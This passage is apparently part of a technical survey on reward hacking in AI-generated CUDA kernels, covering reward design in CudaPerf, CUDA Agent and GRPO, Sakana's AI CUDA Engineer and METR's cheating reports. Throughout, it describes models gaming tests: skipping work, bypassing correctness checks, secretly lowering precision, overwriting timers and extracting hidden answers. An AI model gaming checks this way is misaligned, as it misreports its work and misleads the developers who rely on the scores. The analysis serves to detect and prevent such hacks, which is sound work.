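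The five random inputs are the weakest safeguard. In CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues found five too few for reliable testing. More inputs of the same kind would still miss a hack like GPT-5.5's fake ReLU. When Zhang and colleagues added their altered inputs, GPT-5.5's average speedup on Level 1 fell from 1.37 to 1.17 against the same baseline. They did not test CUDA Agent.

Numerical precision is another concern. CUDA Agent's instructions set a tolerance of 0.01, ten times looser than the one Zhang and colleagues used, and list 16-bit and TF32 arithmetic among the optimisations to try. *CuTeGen* (2026), a paper on a system that writes kernels with GPT-5, warns that reduced-precision kernels can pass a benchmark's tolerance check yet be too inaccurate for real use. Its evaluation uses a manual audit to exclude speedups that come from lower precision.

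One of CUDA Agent's published programs runs a block of ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, 3.59 times faster than torch.compile. It merges several operations, which is a real improvement, but it also turns on TF32 and lets cuDNN convert 32-bit numbers to a less precise format. Dai and colleagues don't state whether the baseline could use TF32 too. According to Zhang and colleagues, turning on TF32 makes PyTorch more than 1.5 times faster on 24% of KernelBench tasks. If the baseline had TF32 off, lower precision alone could take a program past the top milestone on many of those tasks, and the model would then earn no more reward for improving the program further.

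The same program turns TF32 off in PyTorch's global settings just before it returns its output. If the harness timed the PyTorch baseline afterwards in the same process, the baseline would run without TF32. The paper doesn't give the order of the measurements, so this may never have happened. Running the baseline in a separate process would prevent it, but protecting the harness's files would not.

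### CudaPerf's logarithmic reward

CudaPerf uses a continuous reward instead of milestones. In *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to turn ordinary C programs into CUDA and another to convert PyTorch programs. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and can revise each up to five times. GRPO then updates the model.

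The part of the reward that depends on running the program has three cases:

- A program that does not compile earns −3.
- A program that fails some tests earns −2 × (1 − p), where p is the share of tests it passes.
- A program that passes every test earns clip(log₂ S, −0.5, 4) − 0.5 × cv.

S is the speedup, and cv is the standard deviation of the program's running times divided by their mean. A program with a cv of 10% loses 0.05, about as much as it would lose by running 3.5% slower.

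With a base-2 logarithm, each doubling of speedup adds one point to the reward, so going from 1 to 2 adds as much as going from 8 to 16. If the reward were the raw speedup, the second step would add eight times as much as the first. Because the reward is clipped, it stops increasing at a speedup of 16.

AMDKernelVault, the system for AMD's GPUs, also uses a logarithm but squares it. Liu and colleagues at AMD give a program 0.4 for compiling, another 1.0 for being correct, and min(0.375 × (log₂ S)², 1.5) for speed.

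| Speedup | log₂ of the speedup | CudaPerf's speed term | AMDKernelVault's speed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 4 | 1.5 |

Squaring makes the reward for a 10% speedup almost zero, so timing noise has little effect on the reward. The AMD team also turned off GRPO's division by the standard deviation. CudaPerf keeps this division, so it is more sensitive to timing noise.

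Partial credit for passing tests helps distinguish between failed programs, but CudaPerf's version can score a failed program above a correct one. A program that passes four of five tests gets −0.4, while a correct program that runs at 0.7 times the baseline's speed or slower gets at most −0.5. Slow correct programs were probably common early in training, since single attempts by the untrained model had an average speedup of only 1.2 on the C tasks. Adding a fixed bonus of 1 for passing every test would fix the ranking. The extra point for a program that compiles but fails every test is also risky, since rewards for compiling had backfired in Kevin's early trials.

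### What the speedups are measured against

CudaPerf calculates speedup by dividing the running time of a sequential CPU program by that of the GPU program. On 290 C programs kept out of training, its geometric mean speedup was 11.02, compared with 6.2 for the untrained Qwen3-32B, taking the best of five attempts for each. Most of CudaPerf's speedup comes from moving the work to a GPU, which the untrained model's programs also do. The ratio of the two figures, about 1.8, is therefore a fairer measure of the effect of training. Mahmud and colleagues instead subtract the untrained model's figure from CudaPerf's and describe the difference, 4.82, as an improvement of up to five times.

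CudaPerf's results on KernelBench are even harder to interpret. The paper reports a speedup of 6.41, but it uses the PyTorch program as the sequential baseline and doesn't state whether that program ran on a CPU or a GPU. Neither this speedup nor those for C programs can be compared with the KernelBench speedups in other papers, which use PyTorch on a GPU as the baseline.

The figures for competing models add to the doubt. The correctness and speedup figures for Kevin and o4-mini are identical to those in Kevin's paper, and those for Qwen3-32B match that paper's figures for QwQ-32B, a different model. Yet Kevin's paper reports ordinary averages with 128 kernels per task, while Mahmud and colleagues present their figures as geometric means with five attempts and list online copies of Qwen3-32B and Kevin as their sources. Six numbers are very unlikely to match by chance under such different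 conditions, so these rows were probably copied.

The comparison with CUDA Agent has a different problem, because it may have tested another model working with CUDA Agent's tools and instructions. Mahmud and colleagues report 86% correct for CUDA Agent, well below the 98.8% in its own paper. They ran it from its public working directory. The project page by Dai and colleagues lists that directory and the training tasks as released, but no model weights.

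### Rewarding code that looks fast

CudaPerf's second reward comes from a small neural network that scores a program's code without running it. To train this ranking model, Mahmud and colleagues collected about 2,900 C programs and 1,000 PyTorch programs, each with at least five working CUDA versions. They sorted the versions of each program by measured speedup and paired one from the fastest quarter with one from the slowest. The ranking model learned to give the faster version the higher score, by minimising

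loss = log(1 + exp(−(s_fast − s_slow)))

where s_fast and s_slow are the two scores. The model sees only 11 numbers that a program extracts from the code. One describes memory access. A GPU fetches memory in blocks, so it works best when neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses. Code that does this scores 1, code that skips every other address scores 0.4, and code with gaps of more than four scores −0.5. Other features include the number of threads per block, the amount of copying between CPU and GPU, and the ratio of arithmetic operations to memory accesses.

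The structural score could help when running the programs gives no useful comparison. If all 16 fail to compile, each earns −3, but the score still separates them. It also separates programs that have all passed the 16-fold limit.

But code can have these features without running faster. Suppose a kernel has four arithmetic operations and four memory accesses, a ratio of 1. The extraction formula, tanh(0.25 × ratio), gives a feature value of 0.24. If the model adds 36 arithmetic operations whose results are never used, the ratio rises to 10 and the feature to 0.99. The compiler would normally delete those operations, so the running time wouldn't change. Adding a kernel that the program never calls could also raise the memory score, which is an average over all the kernels. Whether such tricks increase the reward depends on what the ranking model has learned, but its training examples were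 working programs written before anyone rewarded these features.

Dr. Kernel's bonus for share of GPU time carries a similar risk, but it applies only to correct programs. CudaPerf adds the structural score to every program's reward, and the paper doesn't mention requiring the program to be correct. Suppose one program passes four of five tests and has a structural score of 1.5, while another is correct, runs twice as fast as the baseline and has a structural score of 0. Before any deduction for unstable timing, the incorrect program gets a reward of 1.1 and the correct one gets 1.0.

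The structural score also has no size limit, because the ranking loss depends only on the difference between two scores. A difference of 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence that one program is faster, affects the reward as much as a fourfold speedup. Limiting the score to a small range and adding it only when a program is correct would prevent it from outweighing the tests. However, adding it only to correct programs would remove its benefit in groups where every program fails.

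Mahmud and colleagues trained versions of CudaPerf with only one of the two rewards, which gives some evidence of how real this risk is. The table shows the share of correct programs and the speedup on their own C tasks and on BabelTower, a separate set of 233 C programs.

| Training | Own tasks, correct | Own tasks, speedup | BabelTower, correct | BabelTower, speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-32B) | 72% | 6.2 | 86% | 4.92 |
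| Structural reward only | 75% | 6.9 | 81% | 4.6 |
| Execution reward only | 81% | 9.3 | 87% | 6.1 |
| Both | 89% | 11.02 | 94% | 9.02 |

On BabelTower, training with the structure reward alone made the model's code slightly worse in both correctness and speed than no training. This is consistent with the model learning to include the right features without writing better code. The differences are small, though, and the same reward helped a little on the team's own tasks.

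Adding the structural reward to the execution reward looks much more useful. On the team's own tasks, it raised the speedup by 18% and the share of correct programs by 8 points. On BabelTower, the gains were 48% and 7 points. The two rewards may work well together because failed tests and slow timings correct some of the ranking model's mistakes. However, each figure seems to come from a single training run. The code model also receives the feature values as written feedback between attempts, and the paper doesn't state whether the version without the structural reward still received them.

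Mahmud and colleagues do not report checking for padded code or unused kernels. They show that the ranking model's training loss levelled off, but not how often it picks the faster of two programs outside its training data. A more direct check would compare structural scores with measured speedups at the start and end of training. If the scores kept rising while the speedups did not, the code model would be learning to raise its structural score instead of writing faster code.

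## False speedups from a search system and from frontier models

CUDA-L1's false speedups came from a model in training, but a system can also produce them without being trained on speed. In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which searched for fast kernels using existing language models, without changing the models' weights. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. By 22 February, a reader had found that some kernels bypassed the correctness check.

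### The AI CUDA Engineer

The system used evolutionary search. Language models wrote kernels, a harness tested and timed them, and the models built on the best ones in the next round. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Sakana tried models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, and claimed that the resulting kernels ran faster than both ordinary and compiled PyTorch.

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. In an update on X, reproduced on the wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited readers such as @main_horse with exposing the cheating and described a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that avoided the correctness check in a number of cases.

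This resembles the flaw that Kevin's team fixed in KernelBench's harness. The memory for a kernel's output could still hold PyTorch's answer, so a kernel that did nothing could pass. Scaling Intelligence Lab lists such kernels among the benchmark's common hacks. Sakana's exploit may have worked the same way, although "memory exploit" could also describe other faults.

The corrected gains were far smaller. David Ha put the preliminary results "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or speedups of 1.1 to 2 times, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. The original announcement's web address now shows only the abstract of a follow-up paper, Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*.

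Search can favour false speedups for much the same reason as training. Suppose 1% of attempts contain an error that the harness mistakes for a huge speedup. In 100 independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one has such an error, and that kernel ranks first. An accidental bug is enough, even if the model isn't looking for an exploit. If the search shows its top-ranked kernels to the model as examples, later attempts may copy the bug.

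Unlike training, search doesn't change the model, but its false speedups could still become rewards in someone else's training run. Sakana released its kernels and their speedup scores as a dataset, and the project page for *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, 2025) suggests using it to train open models, including by offline reinforcement learning.

The case shows that a speed reward can produce false speedups without updating a model's weights. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed to the reward hacking. Models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they may have picked up a tendency to exploit tests there.

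### Correct answers to flawed tasks

In the follow-up paper, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the search on KernelBench's 200 Level 1 and Level 2 tasks. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks they considered flawed.

They excluded a task if its outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, or if the outputs hardly changed with the input, the random seed or the position in the array. Such outputs make it easy to pass with a constant or a rough approximation. They also excluded tasks whose PyTorch baseline Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged to be inefficient or to contain redundant work. Their lists contain 88 tasks, 19 from Level 1 and 69 from Level 2.

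Two published kernels show how much a few tasks can raise an average speedup. One ran 51 times faster than PyTorch on the diagonal-matrix task, where CUDA-L1 and CUDA Agent found the same shortcut. The other had a speedup of 124 on a task that includes a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. The list here contains only one number, so the softmax always returns 1, whatever the slow convolution before it produces. Later steps turn that 1 into another constant, which the kernel writes into every position of the output. The kernel's code still contains the convolution loops, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them. If both kernels count towards the average speedup of 3.13, together they add almost 0.9 to it.

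Both kernels give the right answer for any ordinary input to the task as written, unlike the February kernels that avoided the correctness check. Lange and colleagues still call both kernels cheating and their speedups fake. Better tests would catch a kernel that returns leftover memory, but not the softmax kernel, whose speedup comes from a flaw in the task.

The filter also removes some real improvements. Of the 88 excluded tasks, 62 met none of the numerical criteria and were excluded only on Claude's judgement. One of them is GELU, a function common in language models, which Zhang and colleagues use as their example of a genuine optimisation. PyTorch runs seven separate kernels for it, each reading and writing the whole array, while GPT-5.5's version does everything in one pass and is 8.5 times faster. The filtered figure of 1.49 therefore omits some useful gains as well as the unusable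 ones included in 3.13.

Zhang and colleagues exclude only three tasks, whose output is always zero. GPT-5.5 simply returned zeros on them, for speedups of 71, 34 and 235. Including these would have raised its Level 2 average from 0.85 to about 0.98, even though that average is a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extreme values than an ordinary mean.

#### A benchmark with varied inputs

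Lange and colleagues also built a benchmark, robust-kbench, from parts of real networks, including ResNet, the language model Llama and a small image classifier. Its harness can test a kernel on several input sizes and starting weights. Some tasks also require the backward pass, which calculates the gradients needed for training.

On these tasks, the search found speedups of up to 2.5x over eager PyTorch for the forward pass and smaller ones for the backward pass. These results are much closer to Ha's preliminary estimate than to the original claim. Each kernel cost about $5 in model fees and took less than two hours on four GPUs.

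Before testing kernels on a GPU, the system uses language models to check them for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numerical results. In each round, the models write eight kernels and the harness runs the four that look most likely to work. This screening raised the share of valid forward-pass kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. The three checks were right only 73% to 82% of the time on small test sets, so they are more useful for saving GPU time than for certifying that a kernel is correct.

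### Kernels that fit only the test

A kernel can be fast and correct in the test but slow or wrong elsewhere. Lange and colleagues optimised each kernel for one input size, then timed it on others. The kernels for two simple operations, one for normalisation and one for a linear layer followed by ReLU, lost speed on the new sizes, but the kernel for a ResNet block kept its advantage.

When a production model always uses the same layer dimensions, it is often good engineering to write them into the kernel so the compiler can optimise for them. One of GPT-5.5's kernels fixes the number of channels at 64, which lets the compiler unroll a loop and keep intermediate values in the GPU's fastest storage. The kernel is 2.2 times faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues consider this specialisation legitimate, so their harness changes the input values but never the sizes.

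If someone used the same kernel on a layer with 128 channels, it would silently ignore the extra ones. One added line could check the size and use PyTorch for other cases, which would make the specialised kernel safe to reuse. Without that check, the kernel is acceptable only where the surrounding program guarantees the size.

But tests at new sizes alone would miss GPT-5.5's fake ReLU, which skipped the work only at the original test's exact size. A harness therefore needs to try new values at that size as well as any other sizes the task is meant to support.

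#### Relying on the test's values

Testing with negative inputs catches the fake ReLU, but some kernels rely on less obvious properties of their inputs. The table shows five examples from Zhang and colleagues' audit.

| Model and task | Speedup | What the kernel relies on | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ReLU | 374 | No negative inputs | Wrong output |
| GPT-5.5, sequence with 64 channels | 2.2 | At most 64 channels | Wrong output |
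| GPT-5.5, cumulative product | 4.3 | A product that soon reaches zero | Correct but slower |
| Kimi K2.6, hinge loss | 8.3 | Random inputs without structure | Wrong output |
| Gemini 3 Flash, NetVLAD | 1.1 | No group of features that is almost zero | Wrong scale |

The hinge-loss task multiplies each number in a large table by a target of +1 or −1 and then averages the errors. Kimi's kernel uses the target for the number's row instead of its column. With about a billion random numbers, the two averages are almost the same, so the kernel passed all four versions of the inputs. On real data, where the columns differ, its result could be badly wrong. This looks more like a bug than a deliberate trick, but a reward based on these tests would reinforce it either way.

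The cumulative-product kernel is harder to classify. It goes through a list of 32,768 numbers, multiplying them in turn and recording each intermediate product, but stops when the product is too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. With the test inputs, this happens within about the first 150 numbers, and the kernel has already filled the remaining positions with zeros.

Zhang and colleagues count the kernel as a genuine hack. According to one of their two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it would fail on inputs of 1 or more. But the loop stops only when the product is exactly zero, and zero times any finite number is still zero, so the output would be wrong only if an infinite or undefined value came later. The speedup does depend on the test inputs, because the loop would have to run to the end on inputs close to 1. Timing the kernel on such inputs would show this, but Zhang and colleagues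 measure speed only on the original ones.

An assumption about values is reasonable if it follows from the task. For example, if image data is never negative, a kernel for that data can use that fact. An assumption that holds only because of how the harness draws its random numbers defeats the purpose.

#### Relying on the test's tolerance

A faster low-precision kernel is a real improvement if the user accepts the loss of accuracy and the baseline is allowed to use the same number format. Using lower precision is reward hacking if the task requires 32-bit arithmetic and the kernel calculates in 16 bits, then converts the result back to 32 bits so that it passes.

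*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, rejected 589 (14.5%) of the kernels that AI agents submitted. The most common exploit was secretly lowering the precision, found in 259 kernels (6.4% of all submissions). Another 134 overwrote functions such as the one that reports the running time, 100 hid work in queues that the timer did not track, and 67 replayed stored results.

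A stricter tolerance would catch some low-precision kernels, but it can also reject legitimate ones. GPUs sum long lists in parallel, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of Level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. The average speedup covers only kernels that pass, and the stricter test mostly removed slow kernels with large sums, so the average rose from 0.90 to 1.25 even though the model had not written any better kernels.

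Inaccuracy can also come from the formula. For a task with a normalisation, GPT-5.5 made a mistake that human programmers also make. It computed the variance with a well-known shortcut, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The shortcut needs fewer passes over the data but loses accuracy when the two terms are nearly equal. The error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs and reached 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled them.

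### How often frontier models take shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues' study is the best of the 2026 audits for this question because it gives seven frontier models the same prompt and no feedback. Each model wrote five kernels per task. On 35 of the 250 tasks (14%), at least one model produced a kernel that passed the standard test but failed on the altered inputs. Twenty-six of these 35 tasks were single operations.

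The count combines seven models and includes honest errors such as the inaccurate variance, so it does not mean that models cheated on 14% of tasks. It does show that a model can write a false speedup without seeing any earlier timings. Choosing the fastest correct kernel out of five is also a small search, and it favours a hack whenever one passes the correctness check. But the developers may have trained these models on speed tasks, so the study does not show whether the false speedups came from that training or from the prompt alone.

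The audit may also have missed some faulty kernels. It confirmed four hacks, 0.9% of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the stricter tests, but the manual review covered only the six kernels that both judges had flagged. Claude alone had flagged eight more, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications whose outputs happen to stay within the tolerance. If so, these are wrong programs too, and the total rises to 12 (2.6%). GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly over rare cases such as undefined values.

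To remove the four confirmed hacks, the team took the test inputs and their sizes out of the prompt and had the models write new kernels. None of the hacks reappeared. But the team also argues that a fast kernel has to be written for specific sizes. A prompt could instead give the sizes and leave out the code that generates the values.

Shortcuts also appear on ordinary code. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* describes frontier models that exploited the test system on GSO, a benchmark of code-optimisation tasks. Some earlier experiments provoked cheating with tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The GSO tasks are difficult but realistic, so the models could have earned their scores without cheating.

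In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents repeatedly optimise kernels and other algorithms against one measure, and the researchers also score the results on real tasks that the agents cannot see. A growing gap between the two scores would show when the search starts to exploit the measure.

### METR's findings

In June 2025, METR reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks, especially by OpenAI's o3. In one task, the model must shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes another model, while preserving the model the script produces. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* calls this the most hackable task in the set. As with a kernel task, the weak point is that a script can skip the work. If it obtains an acceptable model without doing the training, it can finish almost at once, so the score depends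 on whether the harness detects the shortcut.

Instructions not to cheat have had mixed results on speed tasks. In one agent experiment described earlier, an instruction greatly reduced the number of solutions made only of PyTorch calls, but instructions did not keep CUDA-L1 from exploiting the timer. METR (2026) believes the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, which makes cheating rates from different studies hard to compare.

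METR reported in a 2026 post that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how fast the model's code runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR bases the estimate on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

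| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

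When the harness catches a hack, a developer who trains a model on speed has a similar choice between giving it a reward of 0 and leaving it out of the update. Under GRPO, a reward of 0 makes the hack less likely in future, provided that other programs in the group earn more. Leaving it out does not discourage it.

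## One group of programs scored under four rewards

A hack that the harness misses enters the update like any other program, and the reward formula determines how much damage it does there. A small calculation illustrates how RLPF, Kevin, CUDA-L1 and Dr. Kernel differ on this point. It uses invented running times and no trained model.

The task's baseline program takes 100 ms, and the expert reference takes 20 ms. In a group of eight programs, one does not compile, one returns the wrong output, and two are copies of the baseline. Three are honest attempts that take 99, 40 and 20 ms. The last program skips the work but still passes the tests and is measured at 2 ms.

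RLPF mainly rewards a correct program for the share of the gap to the expert that it closes, and gives failed programs up to 0.10. Kevin gives a correct program 0.3 plus its speedup, CUDA-L1 gives the speedup alone, and Dr. Kernel gives 1 plus the speedup (capped at 3). The calculation leaves out Dr. Kernel's profiling bonus, any credit for later attempts, and all safeguards, including Kevin's word bans and CUDA-L1's clipping.

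| Program | Time | RLPF | Kevin | CUDA-L1 | Dr. Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong output | – | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each copy of the baseline | 100 ms | 0.15 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Correct | 99 ms | 0.17 | 1.31 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| Correct | 40 ms | 0.91 | 2.80 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Correct, expert level | 20 ms | 1.26 | 5.30 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Fake | 2 ms | 1.26 | 50.30 | 50.00 | 4.00 |

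The standard GRPO formula turns these rewards into the following advantages.

| Program | RLPF | Kevin | CUDA-L1 | Dr. Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | −0.98 | −0.48 | −0.47 | −1.46 |
| Wrong output | −0.78 | −0.48 | −0.47 | −1.46 |
| Each copy of the baseline | −0.69 | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.13 |
| Correct, 99 ms | −0.64 | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.12 |
| Correct, 40 ms | +0.80 | −0.31 | −0.31 | +0.88 |
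| Correct, 20 ms | +1.49 | −0.15 | −0.16 | +1.21 |
| Fake, 2 ms | +1.49 | +2.63 | +2.63 | +1.21 |

The standard deviation here uses a divisor of eight, the number of programs. Some software uses seven instead, which only makes every advantage about 6% smaller.

### Rewards without a cap

Under Kevin's and CUDA-L1's rewards, the update reinforces only the fake. Its false speedup of 50 raises the group's average reward above even the expert-level program's. If the harness had detected the fake and given it 0, then under Kevin's reward the expert-level program would have received +2.24 and the 40 ms program +0.77.

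Even a false speedup of just over 10 would make the 40 ms program's advantage negative in this group, and one of just over 30 would do the same to the expert-level program's. CUDA-L1's uncorrected timings showed speedups as high as 449. Kevin's correctness bonus doesn't prevent this, because the fake earns it too.

The expert-level program is below average mainly because the reward is uncapped. It would be below average even without GRPO's normalisation, which Baronio and colleagues blame for reinforcing copies of the PyTorch program so strongly, because dividing by the standard deviation never changes the sign of an advantage.

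### Rewards with a cap

The fake does less damage under RLPF and Dr. Kernel. Both still encourage the 40 ms and 20 ms programs, although some of the encouragement goes to the fake instead. Under RLPF, failing to catch the fake lowers the expert-level program's advantage by about a quarter, from 2.08 to 1.49.

RLPF bases its cap on each task's expert reference, while Dr. Kernel uses a cap of 3 for all tasks. Under Dr. Kernel's cap, every correct program that runs in less than about 33 ms earns the same reward, so going from 30 ms to 20 ms doesn't increase it. Liu and colleagues chose 3 because larger speedups are uncommon for current models.

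Under either cap, the fake and the expert-level program get identical advantages, so training gives more total reinforcement to whichever behaviour the model produces more often. That may be faking, which is often easier than matching an expert.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a GRPO experiment with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. At the start, the checker accepted 69.5% of the model's answers, but only 30.5% of all its answers were correct, so about 56% of the accepted answers were hacks. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, and only 2.2% of all answers were correct. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. The starting model already produced many hacks, so the experiment shows how hacking spreads but provides little evidence about how it begins.

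A cap also gives a modest fake the same reward as an extreme one. Under RLPF, a fake timed at 20 ms earns the full 1.26 and looks much less suspicious than one at 2 ms. This matters for a safeguard like CUDA-L1's checking model, which activates when the reward jumps sharply.

#### Clipping before normalising

CUDA-L1 smooths rewards by converting each speedup to standard deviations from a mean and clipping the result to between -1.5 and 1.5, before GRPO normalises the group. CUDA-L1 doesn't specify whether the mean and standard deviation used for smoothing come from the group or from a longer history of rewards, but the choice makes a large difference.

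If the normalisation statistics come from the group, the first step gives the fake 2.63, which the clip reduces to 1.5. But the clip also shrinks the group's spread, and GRPO then normalises again by dividing by that smaller spread, which nearly undoes the clipping. The fake ends up with +2.62, and the expert-level program moves only from −0.16 to −0.03.

The running statistics in the team's separate post work better as long as hacks are rare. With the limit at a speedup of 2.6, as in the earlier example, the fake and the expert-level program both get an advantage of +1.26, and the 40 ms program gets +1.15. Once false timings raise the limit to 93, the fake's speedup is no longer clipped, and its advantage returns to +2.63.

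#### Fining a hack that the harness catches

Under GRPO, giving a detected hack a large negative reward instead of 0 can nearly erase the differences between the other programs' advantages. Suppose the harness catches the fake in the example and Kevin's reward for it becomes −1,000. The fake gets an advantage of −2.65, and every other program gets between +0.37 and +0.39, including the one that does not compile. With a reward of 0 for the fake, the program that does not compile would have received −0.89 and the expert-level one +2.24.

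*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves the general version of this result and shows how it affects checks that are too expensive to run on every program. A designer who audits a random fraction of the programs can scale up the penalty for each hack found to make up for the unexamined ones. This gives the same update on average as auditing every program if there is no division by the standard deviation. With the division, the size of the penalty has little effect, and any hack the audit missed in the same group is encouraged along with the honest programs.

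The paper works through a group of four hacks and four failures. On its measure, the expected push towards hacking is +0.468 without an audit and −0.468 with a full audit. With scaled-up penalties it is +0.016, so the audits roughly cancel the push but don't discourage hacking. The paper proposes auditing whole groups and scaling the resulting change in the advantages after GRPO has normalised them.

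### When the size of the gap disappears

The same division affects groups without any hacks. Consider two groups of eight under RLPF's reward.

| Group | Reward gap | Advantage of the best program | Advantage of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven do not compile, one has the wrong output | 0.10 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Seven have the wrong output, one is at expert level | 1.16 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

GRPO gives the best program in each group the same advantage, even though the first group's best program is useless and the second's is as good as a program can be under this reward. The lead is also 11.6 times as large in the second group. Whenever one program in a group of eight scores higher than the other seven and those seven tie, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, regardless of the size of its lead.

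This may be why Kevin's early models over-optimised rewards for compiling and running. Under GRPO, even a small reward for partial progress can have a large influence, because its influence depends mostly on how often it separates programs in a group. Suppose that, early in training, for every group with a single correct program, there are 30 groups with a single program that compiles but gives the wrong output. If those groups look like the two in the table, the total push towards merely compiling is 30 times the push towards being correct. Without the division, the ratio would be only 2.6.

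A correct program also has to compile, so the two incentives conflict only if trivial programs are the easiest to compile. A model that learns to write trivial programs may then keep writing them, because a group of eight wrong outputs gives it no further signal.

The Kevin paper does not propose this explanation, and RLPF's results count against a simple version of it, because the RLPF model learned to write correct programs despite the rewards for partial progress. It would help to know how often each kind of group occurred in the two training runs. Jing and colleagues note that their reward curves do not show how many groups had identical rewards.

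Small gaps between rewards cause trouble outside programming too. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators using a reward model that often gave similar images almost the same score. They show that the size of GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the group's scores, so nearly equal scores produce large updates. In their experiments, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. They call this problem an "illusory advantage" and argue that clipping the advantages only reduces it.

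Their alternative is to compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. If this method were applied to the eight programs above, with failed programs ranked as in RLPF, the fake would get +1.55 and the expert-level program +1.12, even with an uncapped speedup. But the 99 ms program would get +0.27 for beating two copies of the baseline by 1%, which could be timer noise. A ranking by speed would have to count such close results as ties.

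### GRPO without the division

The best-known version of GRPO without the division is Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which found that standard GRPO can make wrong answers progressively longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains Dr. GRPO's two changes: the advantage becomes the reward minus the group's average, and the loss no longer averages over the length of each answer. That averaging spread the penalty for a wrong answer across its tokens, so each token in a longer answer received a smaller penalty.

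Kevin adopted the change to the length calculation but kept dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. Kernel, TritonRL and AMDKernelVault leave the division out. In the two groups above, subtracting only the average gives the best programs +0.09 and +1.02, which preserves the difference between a wrong program and an excellent one.

For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows exactly what effect the division has. In large groups, Dr. GRPO increases the success rate p itself, while standard GRPO increases 2 arcsin √p, which rises steeply near 0 and 1. Under standard GRPO, raising the success rate on a task from 1% to 2% therefore counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. A designer may want that emphasis on rare successes, but it applies equally to a hack that only occasionally passes the tests.

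Dropping the division also changes the size of the updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantage shrinks nearly threefold with one success in a group of eight, and by up to ten times in groups of 64 to 128. Some of the difference between the two versions at the same learning rate may therefore come from smaller updates.

Two papers offer theoretical reasons to leave the division out. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that when models predict random yes-or-no outcomes, the expected advantage is proportional to the true one without the division, but dividing biases it in a way that depends on the model's current predictions. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) looks at rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, as the Alibaba team's speed reward does. In a group of two, the division leaves only the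 sign of the difference in reward, so a small difference counts as much as a large one. In larger groups, it shifted the mix of answers that training settles on by up to 0.19, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the predicted mix.

Dropping the division doesn't remove every bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that comparing answers only with their own group introduces a bias when training ignores groups in which all answers pass or all fail. The division rescales this bias but doesn't cause it.

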